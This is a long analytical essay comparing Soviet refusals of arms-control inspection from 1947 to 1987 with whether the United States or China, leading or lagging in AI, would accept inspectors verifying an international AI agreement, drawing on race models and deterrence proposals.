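An inspector who toured the Soviet atomic sites in 1947 would have found a research programme and no bombs. Once he had reported where the sites were, American bombers could have attacked them. But the Baruch Plan threatened the programme more directly, by putting it under an international authority. Moscow therefore had a reason to refuse even if nobody ever used an inspector's report against it.

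On 9 June 1947 the Soviet government issued a harsh new law on state secrets. Two days later it proposed international inspectors at atomic plants. The two measures hardly conflicted in practice, since the American bombs were to be eliminated first. Kokeyev and Androsov add that the proposal left peaceful atomic research unrestricted, which would have let Soviet physicists go on learning.

These years therefore support weakness as a motive, though mainly in the form of a lag that Moscow meant to close.

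### Three inspections a year

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They unanimously recommended a worldwide network of control posts, 37 of them in Asia, and inspections at the sites of tremors that might have been explosions. In November, the month of the Berlin ultimatum, Moscow included the control posts in a draft treaty. On 26 July 1960 it offered three inspections a year on its own territory, at any time and without hindrance, if instruments recorded a suspicious tremor. Washington and London insisted on 20 a year.

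When Moscow made this offer, it had four ICBM launchers and claimed to be years ahead in missile production. A government that wanted to hide its missile strength could safely make it, because visitors to a tremor site would not have counted missiles. Officials who wanted to keep everything secret would have had no reason to treat tremor sites differently from launch pads.

The later haggling over the number of inspections is harder to explain by military weakness. Under the American terms that Kokeyev and Androsov report from 1963, each inspection would have covered 500 square kilometres. Seven inspections would have covered less than a six-thousandth of the Soviet Union and revealed no more about its total number of missiles than three inspections would.

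However, inspectors might have seen something on the way. Khrushchev warned of espionage in December 1962 and suggested limiting inspections to earthquake zones, which were mostly in Central Asia and the Far East, far from the missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security measures during the journey. He refused to exclude regions with few earthquakes, where an unexplained tremor would be especially suspicious, but he admitted that a tremor might occur at a sensitive defence site and called this "a real problem".

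### After the bluff collapsed

Gilpatric's speech of October 1961 left Khrushchev with no missile bluff to protect, but Moscow then became less willing to admit inspectors. In 1962 the Americans offered to allow only a very small number of inspections, "possibly three" a year, in a large, seismically quiet zone covering the Soviet heartland, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. That spring Moscow rejected on-site inspection altogether. *No Neutral Men*, an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, described the refusal as beginning to look like a convenient way to avoid a treaty. It added that Washington had last raised its own demands just when Moscow had been ready to settle.

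Khrushchev did not renew his offer of two or three inspections a year until December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. This was no more than he had offered in 1960, though Washington now had a good idea of his missile strength. He wrote to Kennedy on 7 January 1963 that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was agreeing to a quota only for the sake of a treaty.

Part of the deadlock came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had called two to four inspections acceptable, while Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States then lowered its demand to seven. In *ENDC/PV.108*, its delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that this figure was a move towards the Soviet position and a sign of American interest in a ban. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in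 seismology had made American insistence on inspection look unwarranted.

The two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations. Moscow offered three, while the Western governments wanted seven, with up to eight visits a year to each, or as many as 56 trips by foreigners in addition to the seven inspections. In April 1963 they suggested spreading inspections over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report, gave the total as 30, slightly more than four a year, and said Khrushchev had hinted at withdrawing even his existing offer. In July Moscow proposed leaving underground tests out of the treaty. In August the three governments signed a ban on all other tests, without any inspections.

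Fear of revealing a small number of missiles cannot explain this sequence. Fear of revealing their locations explains it better, because the Soviet force was still vulnerable, but the Americans had already offered to protect sensitive sites. Distrust of foreigners travelling around the country is a more likely reason for the low quota. Soviet leaders may also have cared too little about a complete test ban to make large concessions for it. The same may be true of the Americans, who would not lower their demand from seven inspections to three.

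### Satellites and parity

Moscow at first condemned American photographic satellites as a violation of international law, but in 1963 it stopped objecting and never officially explained why. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* notes that satellites gave American planners the kind of target data that Moscow had refused to provide under Open Skies. SIPRI thinks the most likely reason for the change is that Soviet officials saw how useful their own satellites would be. American silence also helped, since no president publicly admitted that satellites were photographing Soviet territory until Carter did in 1978.

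The Soviet Union was still well behind the United States in 1963, so its tolerance of satellites does not fit the simple theory that it refused inspection to hide its weakness. But it had little choice, because it could not turn satellites away at the border as it could inspectors.

SALT relied on these satellites. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers. The Soviet Union then had 1,618 ICBMs and the United States had 1,054. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or to hide weapons from them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also required similar weapons to have visible differences, so that a satellite could distinguish a bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles from one carrying bombs. According to Soviet figures reproduced by Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviet Union dismantled 616 launchers and bombers under the two agreements, and the United States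 dismantled 290.

Parity is a weaker test than it first appears, because Washington had stopped demanding inspectors for missiles and Moscow had little to refuse.

The test-ban talks of 1977–80 offer a better comparison with 1960, because the subject was the same. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed that any party could ask for an inspection, and that the host could refuse if it gave reasons. In 1960 Moscow had offered only three inspections a year, but without a right of refusal. In the later talks it was more forthcoming about seismic stations, and would have accepted ten on its soil if Britain had accepted ten on British territories, but Britain offered one. In a 1976 treaty, Moscow also agreed to let American observers visit the sites of underground explosions set off for peaceful purposes, such as engineering work, although neither country ratified the treaty until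 much later.

In another field, missile testing, Moscow became more secretive after parity. During a test flight, a missile radios back measurements, called telemetry, that can help foreign analysts judge how much it can carry and how accurate it is. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after spies had told it how much American satellites could pick up. Encryption was cheap and the information was valuable, so even a strong country had good reason to hide it.

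Kokeyev and Androsov conclude that Soviet caution about inspection was understandable before parity, but that keeping the same position afterwards was "an anachronism". They believe the two governments could have agreed on more effective verification in the 1970s. As officials writing in 1990, they had an interest in making the old policy look outdated, but they defend the earlier refusals. Their distinction fits the record fairly well, because a motive that made military sense in the 1950s had become a habit by the 1970s.

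### Why Moscow changed its mind

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 15 January 1986 he published a programme for abolishing nuclear weapons, in which he accepted on-site inspections and offered to agree on "any other additional verification measures". The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, more than three months later, so the accident cannot have started the change, though it probably strengthened the case for it. The government said nothing in public for nearly three days, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and Soviet leaders could see how much secrecy had harmed them.

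The Stockholm agreement followed in September. It allowed European states, the United States and Canada to inspect military activities they suspected of breaking the rules, and no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. Moscow had offered the same number for the test ban in 1960, but the Stockholm inspections covered armies.

The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further. In the first round of inspections, to check the declared data, the Americans visited 117 Soviet facilities and the Soviets visited 32 American ones. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to listed sites over 13 years. American inspectors could stay permanently at a missile factory in Votkinsk, and in return Soviet inspectors could stay at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20, but it also made the SS-25, a modern mobile ICBM that The Moscow Times (2012) calls the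 jewel in the crown of the Soviet strategic forces. The inspectors had to check that no SS-20 left the factory inside an SS-25 container.

By 1987, Moscow sometimes wanted more inspection than Washington did. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), most of that year's proposals for still more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. Some Soviet proposals also served other purposes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches*, Western delegates said that a Soviet plan to inspect every space launch was aimed largely at President Reagan's missile defence programme.

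Gorbachev had practical reasons to want the INF Treaty. NATO's programme in Western Europe included 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, and Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, notes that such weapons could reach vital Soviet targets quickly. Both sides' missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them, and Washington again demanded inspectors. Brezhnev had never had to choose between inspectors and an agreement during SALT, but when the INF talks of the early 1980s forced that choice, he and his successor Andropov refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections.

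Gorbachev also wanted to relieve an economy burdened by military spending. In 1965, Bloomfield and colleagues had raised the hypothesis, without asserting it, that Soviet interest in arms control would be high when the burden of armaments was excessive and the leaders accepted Western superiority as permanent. On this view, weakness could also lead Moscow towards an agreement. Whether Moscow then accepted inspectors would depend on how dangerous it thought they were.

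Soviet leaders revised that judgement between 1985 and 1987. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and Politburo records, write that the leaders came to believe the military opposed inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. On this view, inspectors might embarrass the officers but would hardly affect the balance of power. There is less evidence about the KGB. It wanted to delay publishing the military budget, but that does not show how hard it fought the INF inspections.

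The military balance had changed little since 1980, so the reversal fits the prediction that secrecy would last until new leaders changed the rules. It also fits the idea that inspection had become safe once the Soviet Union reached military parity, but nobody in power had wanted to find out.

### A moment of uncertainty

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026), which uses about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, offers another explanation for the timing. Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country makes its rivals less sure what it will do. Rivals that had been almost certain it would cheat may now think an agreement is worth the risk, even if they don't trust the new leaders, but only with intensive monitoring. In her account, uncertainty is greatest when a government thinks its rival is equally likely to have a strong or a weak incentive to cheat.

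The INF talks illustrate the argument. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel to decide how much verification to demand, and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections. In a December 1986 memorandum, Vitalii Kataev judged that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home.

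Vaynman's argument that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average helps explain why both governments were willing to try one with so many inspections. It explains the earlier refusals less well. Stalin's death in 1953 and Khrushchev's fall in 1964 must also have made Washington less certain about Soviet policy, yet neither led to an inspection treaty. These two cases do not refute a claim about averages. But showing that uncertainty changed minds in Moscow would require precise accounts of Soviet thinking about American politics, which Vaynman acknowledges are scarce.

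### Washington retreats

The Americans had called for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the early 1980s, when Moscow was sure to refuse. Their draft treaty of March 1987 still included a right to inspect any facility where they suspected forbidden work on missiles. Once Soviet negotiators began to accept intrusive inspection, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States.

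In August 1987 Washington reduced its verification demands. According to *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* in the Los Angeles Times, its spokeswoman in Geneva gave a technical reason. Earlier drafts would have let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, so inspectors would have had to count what remained, whereas under a complete ban a single missile would prove cheating.

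That reason was sound, but there were others. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence community and worrying some allies. Coe and Vaynman found that the Americans feared inspections would expose their stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

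The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. A senior CIA official acknowledged in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that there was no guarantee the Soviets had not hidden a missile somewhere on their territory. Kokeyev and Androsov remark that some countries that had long insisted on inspection were now trying to exempt certain areas.

The United States refused inspection although it was neither weak nor especially secretive, so a refusal by itself is poor evidence of either. American officials wanted to protect the quality of their technology, while Khrushchev had feared revealing how many missiles he had and where they were.

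### Was Moscow hiding violations?

Many American critics explained the refusals more simply, arguing that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union cheating. In *The Verification Issue*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) called the record of Soviet treaty violations clear and made it the main argument for strict verification.

A wish to hide treaty violations cannot explain the refusals of the 1940s and 1950s, when there were no nuclear arms treaties to break. A government may still refuse inspection because it plans to cheat on a later treaty, but such a plan leaves few traces until the government carries it out.

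The Krasnoyarsk radar did violate the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow built this one deep inside Siberia. But it was too large to hide, and American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government could lie only about its purpose, claiming it was for tracking objects in space. It let a group of American congressmen visit the site in September 1987, two years before it admitted the violation. Hiding the radar can therefore hardly have been a reason to keep inspectors out of missile bases elsewhere.

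Biological weapons are a much stronger case. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Inspectors could have exposed the programme, but the convention did not provide for inspections, so Moscow could break it without having to refuse them.

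The Soviet biological weapons programme was still running when Gorbachev opened the missile bases, so hiding one violation did not require him to refuse all inspection. The INF Treaty limited American inspectors to listed sites, which did not include the programme's laboratories. A right to inspect any site might have given them access. American and British experts first visited some of the laboratories in January 1991, after a defector had described the programme, and their Soviet hosts still denied that it existed.

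## Would a state behind in AI refuse inspection?

American inspectors at a Soviet missile base in 1988 counted missiles and measured containers. For inspectors checking an agreement on AI, what to count would be less obvious, and they might see much more than they needed to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would check both that a state's declared AI projects follow the rules and that it has no undeclared projects of similar size. They would need to know which models, data and code each large project used, and where all the big collections of chips are.

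### What inspectors would learn

The table sorts this information by the two dangers Khrushchev faced, that inspectors would reveal how much he had and where it was.

| What inspectors might see | Exposes quantity? | Exposes targets? | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | No | Estimate how large a model the state can train |
| Origin of chips | Partly | Yes, suppliers | Close smuggling routes, tighten export controls |
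| Data-centre sites | No | Yes | Attack or sabotage them |
| Power supply | Yes | Yes | Work out the number of chips, or cut the lines |
| Size of training runs | Yes | No | Judge how close the state is to the leader |
| Model weights and methods | No | No | Copy them |
| Staff | Partly | Yes, people | Recruit, bribe or detain them |
| Facts already public, such as a visible site's coordinates | No | No | Nothing new, but disclosure may still break secrecy rules |

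An inspector can use a harmless-looking number to work out a sensitive one. If a data centre draws 140 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run at most 100,000 chips. An inspector who has read the electricity meter therefore has little need to count them.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The weights have no Soviet counterpart, because an inspector could not carry off a missile such as the SS-20.

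AI would be hard to inspect even in a state that was not unusually secretive. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish their military from their civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes much besides what they came to check. Governments failed to agree on limits for almost every technology with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons. AI seems to have both, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or software that plans air raids.

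Some of the exposure depends on where a state puts its computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors of one do not see the other. But inspections might not be limited to data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, discusses as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. The draft treaty's own agency would pass what it learned to Washington unfiltered, which is the kind of exposure Khrushchev feared.

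### How far behind China is

Most comparisons put China behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That spring the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months. The last two estimates each favour the side that made them, and models change so fast that both may already be out of date.

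In late 2025 Epoch put open models, whose weights anyone can download, about three months behind closed models, whose weights companies keep private. This lag does not measure the gap between China and the United States. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the comparison groups American open models with the followers and Chinese closed models with the leaders.

China's shortage of compute looks larger than its lag in models. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But the survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and it probably missed more of the Chinese ones because their owners publish less.

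### What China keeps secret

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Kessler had an interest in a low figure, because it would be evidence that his controls were working.

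Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, then head of the American chip designer Nvidia, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that any chips had been diverted. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, alleged smuggling of top-end chips was again under scrutiny in November 2026.

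Beijing has a reason to hide its chip total whether it is high or low. Washington would learn from a low count that export controls hurt China and are worth keeping, and from a high count that the controls leak and need tightening. Investigators could also use serial numbers on smuggled chips to help find the sellers. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe the Soviet total was large, whereas a Chinese official might simply want them not to know China's.

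Chinese institutes also stopped entering their fastest supercomputers in the TOP500, an international ranking. By 2021 at least two Chinese machines had reportedly reached a speed that would have put them at or near the top. A paper on work done with one of them won a major computing prize that year, so that machine was hardly a secret. The usual explanation, inferred from the timing, is that the institutes feared American sanctions, since Washington blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. If it is right, China was hiding its strength rather than a weakness.

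Other practices look more like institutional secrecy. China's revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if disclosed. An inspector could run into this rule in almost any government office. The law also restricts foreign travel by people who handle state secrets, including for a time after they leave their posts.

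The evidence is thinner for AI staff in private companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Its unnamed sources said officials feared the travellers would disclose confidential information, or that the Americans would detain them to gain leverage over China. Both fears could make Beijing reluctant to let foreign inspectors interview its engineers, one of the methods Baker and colleagues propose.

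Chinese law requires public digital maps to use a coordinate system that shifts positions, often by several hundred metres. Like the falsified Soviet maps, this system has lost much of its military value, because programmers have published formulas that undo most of the shift and foreign satellites can locate a data centre without Chinese maps.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The clearest Chinese objection to outside control of AI concerned the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor,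 and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had one.

Its suspicion had some basis, though, because Western researchers had openly proposed such controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party kept renewing their permission to run. He meant this to discourage smuggling, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a way for Washington to turn off Chinese computers.

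The summons is documented, but Beijing's reason for it is not. Beijing may have feared the chips, wanted leverage in the trade talks, or hoped to steer buyers towards Huawei. Any of these motives would make it hard for China to accept verification built into American hardware, even if it were not trying to hide how far behind it is.

### Where the Soviet comparison fails

The United States could not test the Soviet R-7 missile itself, but foreigners can test many of the best Chinese AI models on their own computers because the companies publish the weights. The Commerce Department did this with DeepSeek's models. Such tests would quickly expose false claims about a published model. A company could still be hiding a better model, or claim to be, and tests do not reveal how many chips the company used for training. Inspectors would mostly add knowledge of compute.

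Large data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield cites an American campus with 960 megawatts of power beside a nuclear plant, and writes that by 2030 one training run could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of such a site, but the images don't show which chips are inside or what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to other checks, and they also worry about hidden centres and scattered collections of chips. Still, a government that refuses inspectors keeps far fewer locations secret than Moscow did in 1955.

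A rival that found those locations would also gain less. A US strike on four launch pads in 1961 would have eliminated nearly all the Soviet ICBMs. If the United States destroyed every AI data centre in China, China could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A weak AI sector therefore does not invite a disarming first strike the way a weak missile force does. Sabotage and tighter export controls are more likely dangers. Coe and Vaynman's model still applies, since sanctions count as a form of conflict in it, but the inspected state has less to lose.

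The Soviet General Staff held the data on Soviet weapons, whereas private companies hold much of the information about AI. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that American and Chinese companies do not give their governments the information that even a channel for reporting accidents would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of only 15 million dollars a year. The Chinese government has broad power over technology companies, but it divides oversight among the internet regulator, several ministries and other bodies.

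Inspection could be easier for AI because no general staff alone holds the facts. But companies have their own secrets to protect. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its trade secrets.

### Why a laggard might welcome inspectors

A state that is behind in AI may gain more from inspection than the leader does, depending on what the inspectors enforce. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute for its largest training run and the laggard uses 20. An agreement that freezes both at their present level keeps the laggard at a fifth of the leader's size for as long as it lasts. If the agreement instead caps both at 50, the leader has to halve its largest run, while the laggard can make its own two and a half times as large. The laggard should therefore welcome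 inspectors if they enforce the cap, but resist them if they enforce the freeze.

The Soviet Union reasoned much the same way when it rejected the Baruch Plan, and when Khrushchev proposed to begin disarmament with missiles and bombers. But the state that is ahead can make the same calculation.

The leading and lagging states may still both agree to inspection if they fear the technology more than each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster for everyone. When that risk is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. If they cannot reliably observe one another, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. Inspectors could end such a contest between states by checking whether each had stopped, and the lagging state has as much to lose from the disaster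 as the leader.

China could also ask for chips in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Belfield would go further and make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting safeguards. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of reward keeps B honest, and Saddam Hussein never received it. But chips are a weaker reward if Beijing suspects they contain a foreign off-switch, or wants its companies to stop depending on American suppliers.

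Inspection would have to be mutual, and a Chinese engineer inspecting an American laboratory would probably learn more than an American would in China. Inspection is therefore attractive to the state that is behind, though it alarms the leader. Belfield lists American and allied fears of Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI agency might have to begin without China.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

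Inspectors would tell each state how strong its rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started a small mathematical literature on whether this knowledge makes an AI race safer.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. When *μ* is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

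Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Outcomes are safest when teams do not know their own strength, because they cannot tell whether a risk would be worth taking. But real states know something about their own strength, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns, and neither is always safer.

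When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The danger therefore comes from close races. When capabilities are private, a weak team takes big risks because it fears that it is behind, but disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means that both teams are weak. Where skill matters a great deal, two weak teams are rarer than two close ones, so privacy is safer. In a less hostile race where skill matters little, openness can be safer.

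*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. A higher score now only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. At *m* = 6, a team that leads by 0.1 after subtracting safety wins about 65 per cent of the time. In the paper's main plotted example, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer below roughly *m* = 6 and private knowledge is safer above it. If a small lead guarantees little, a state gains less by cutting corners on safety to get one, and rivals who can see a wide gap compete less.

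They use Khrushchev's missile bluff as an example of a wide gap that secrecy made dangerous. The example fits their model loosely, because the model describes a race to be first with a risky technology, while much of the American effort went into building more missiles of types already under way. Their South African case is more relevant to inspection. South Africa refused international inspection of its reactors, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. A state that is behind may refuse inspection to hide that it is catching up.

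In the model, a laggard might also want its rival to know how far behind it is. In the extreme case where the better score always wins and both capabilities are public, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *η*) × Δ/*η* as long as the gap Δ is smaller than the enmity *η*. With *η* = 0.8, the laggard gets 0.05 if the gap is 0.2, and 0.15 if the gap is 0.6. It does better with the larger gap because the leader can be more careful without losing. On this logic, a state has a reason to invite inspectors if it is far behind in AI and to keep them out if it is close behind.

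A leader might not respond so calmly. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a frontrunner that would race if it were confident of winning can be restrained by doubt about the outcome. Inspectors might remove that doubt. A laggard may also behave worse than the leader expects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fall behind take more risks.

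The two information models leave out much of what worried Soviet leaders. They don't include attacks on data centres, theft of AI models or sanctions after a state learns its rival's position. They also don't include an agreement, so each state sets its own level of safety without inspection. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of publishing capabilities than about whether a state would sign a treaty.

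### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

The reported agreements between the United States and China include no proposal for AI inspectors. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not mention verification. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times before the next summit, said that much depended on how the text defined an "incident" and who would answer on each side.

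Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. An inspector would find this promise very hard to check, because it concerns how officers will use software, and the same program can run with or without a human in charge.

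China's record on other weapons is mixed and does not show how it would respond to a request for AI inspections. It has supported a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, though the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. On nuclear weapons, where it is far behind, China has cited its smaller arsenal as a reason to stay out of talks. When the United States pressed it in 2020 to join arms control talks with Russia, a Chinese official replied that China would gladly take part if the Americans first reduced their arsenal to China's level.

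At the Shenzhen summit it was Trump who objected to outside control of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation and said the United States would not allow it. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. New American limits on chip exports had soured relations days before the summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough there. The leaders' next chance to talk was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

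## Would a state hiding an AI lead refuse inspection?

At Shenzhen, the president who rejected outside control leads the country that is ahead in AI. A leading state has reasons to keep inspectors out, but they differ from Khrushchev's. He claimed more missiles than he had, so Washington would have learned from a count that it could safely press him harder. A state that hides an AI lead claims less than it has, and its rivals would speed up if inspectors revealed the lead. It keeps quiet to avoid countermeasures, as in the theory of feigned weakness.

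Unlike hiding a missile, hiding a company's best AI model means giving up the sales it would bring. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial pressure to keep most breakthroughs visible. They add that a visible commercial business could also serve as cover for military work. Long concealment is therefore most likely where a government pays for the research, or where a head start is worth more than the lost sales.

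### From disclosure to loss

An inspector could help a rival steal a model's weights without copying them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. The rival's hackers could use this knowledge to break in. Stolen weights would save the rival the cost of developing the model, although the rival would need many chips to use it widely.

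Spies may discover an AI lead without any inspection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold calls security at American laboratories "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, inspection would expose more that is still secret in China than in America, even if American laboratories have more worth copying.

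An inspector could reveal a method in one sentence. Suppose a rival has five promising ways to improve its models, only one of which works, and enough chips to test one at a time for three months each. It will need nine months on average to find the right one. If an inspector mentions which method the leader uses, the rival will need only three. A rival with enough chips to test all five at once would have needed three months anyway, so the hint helps a state most when it is short of compute.

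A state that depends on foreign suppliers also risks losing them if its lead is revealed. Evidence of a Chinese lead would give Washington a reason to tighten its export controls. The risk is smaller for American companies, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

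The leading state's gravest fear is that rivals will attack while they still can. If they learn that it is a year away from an overwhelming advantage, they have a year to stop it. Secrecy would leave them less time, perhaps none.

### The case for expecting sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe this last danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The three argue that if any state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

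The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might invent new weapons so quickly that nuclear deterrence stopped working. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, but they could disrupt the project before it succeeded, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. They might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this escalation would hold back from trying to build superintelligence.

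Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A state that started one might turn a lead of months into a lead nobody could close.

MAIM works only if rivals can see enough of each other's projects and are able to sabotage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, and warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would make panic more likely.

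A state with an AI lead may therefore be attacked over what inspectors report if it admits them, or over what its rivals imagine it is doing if it refuses.

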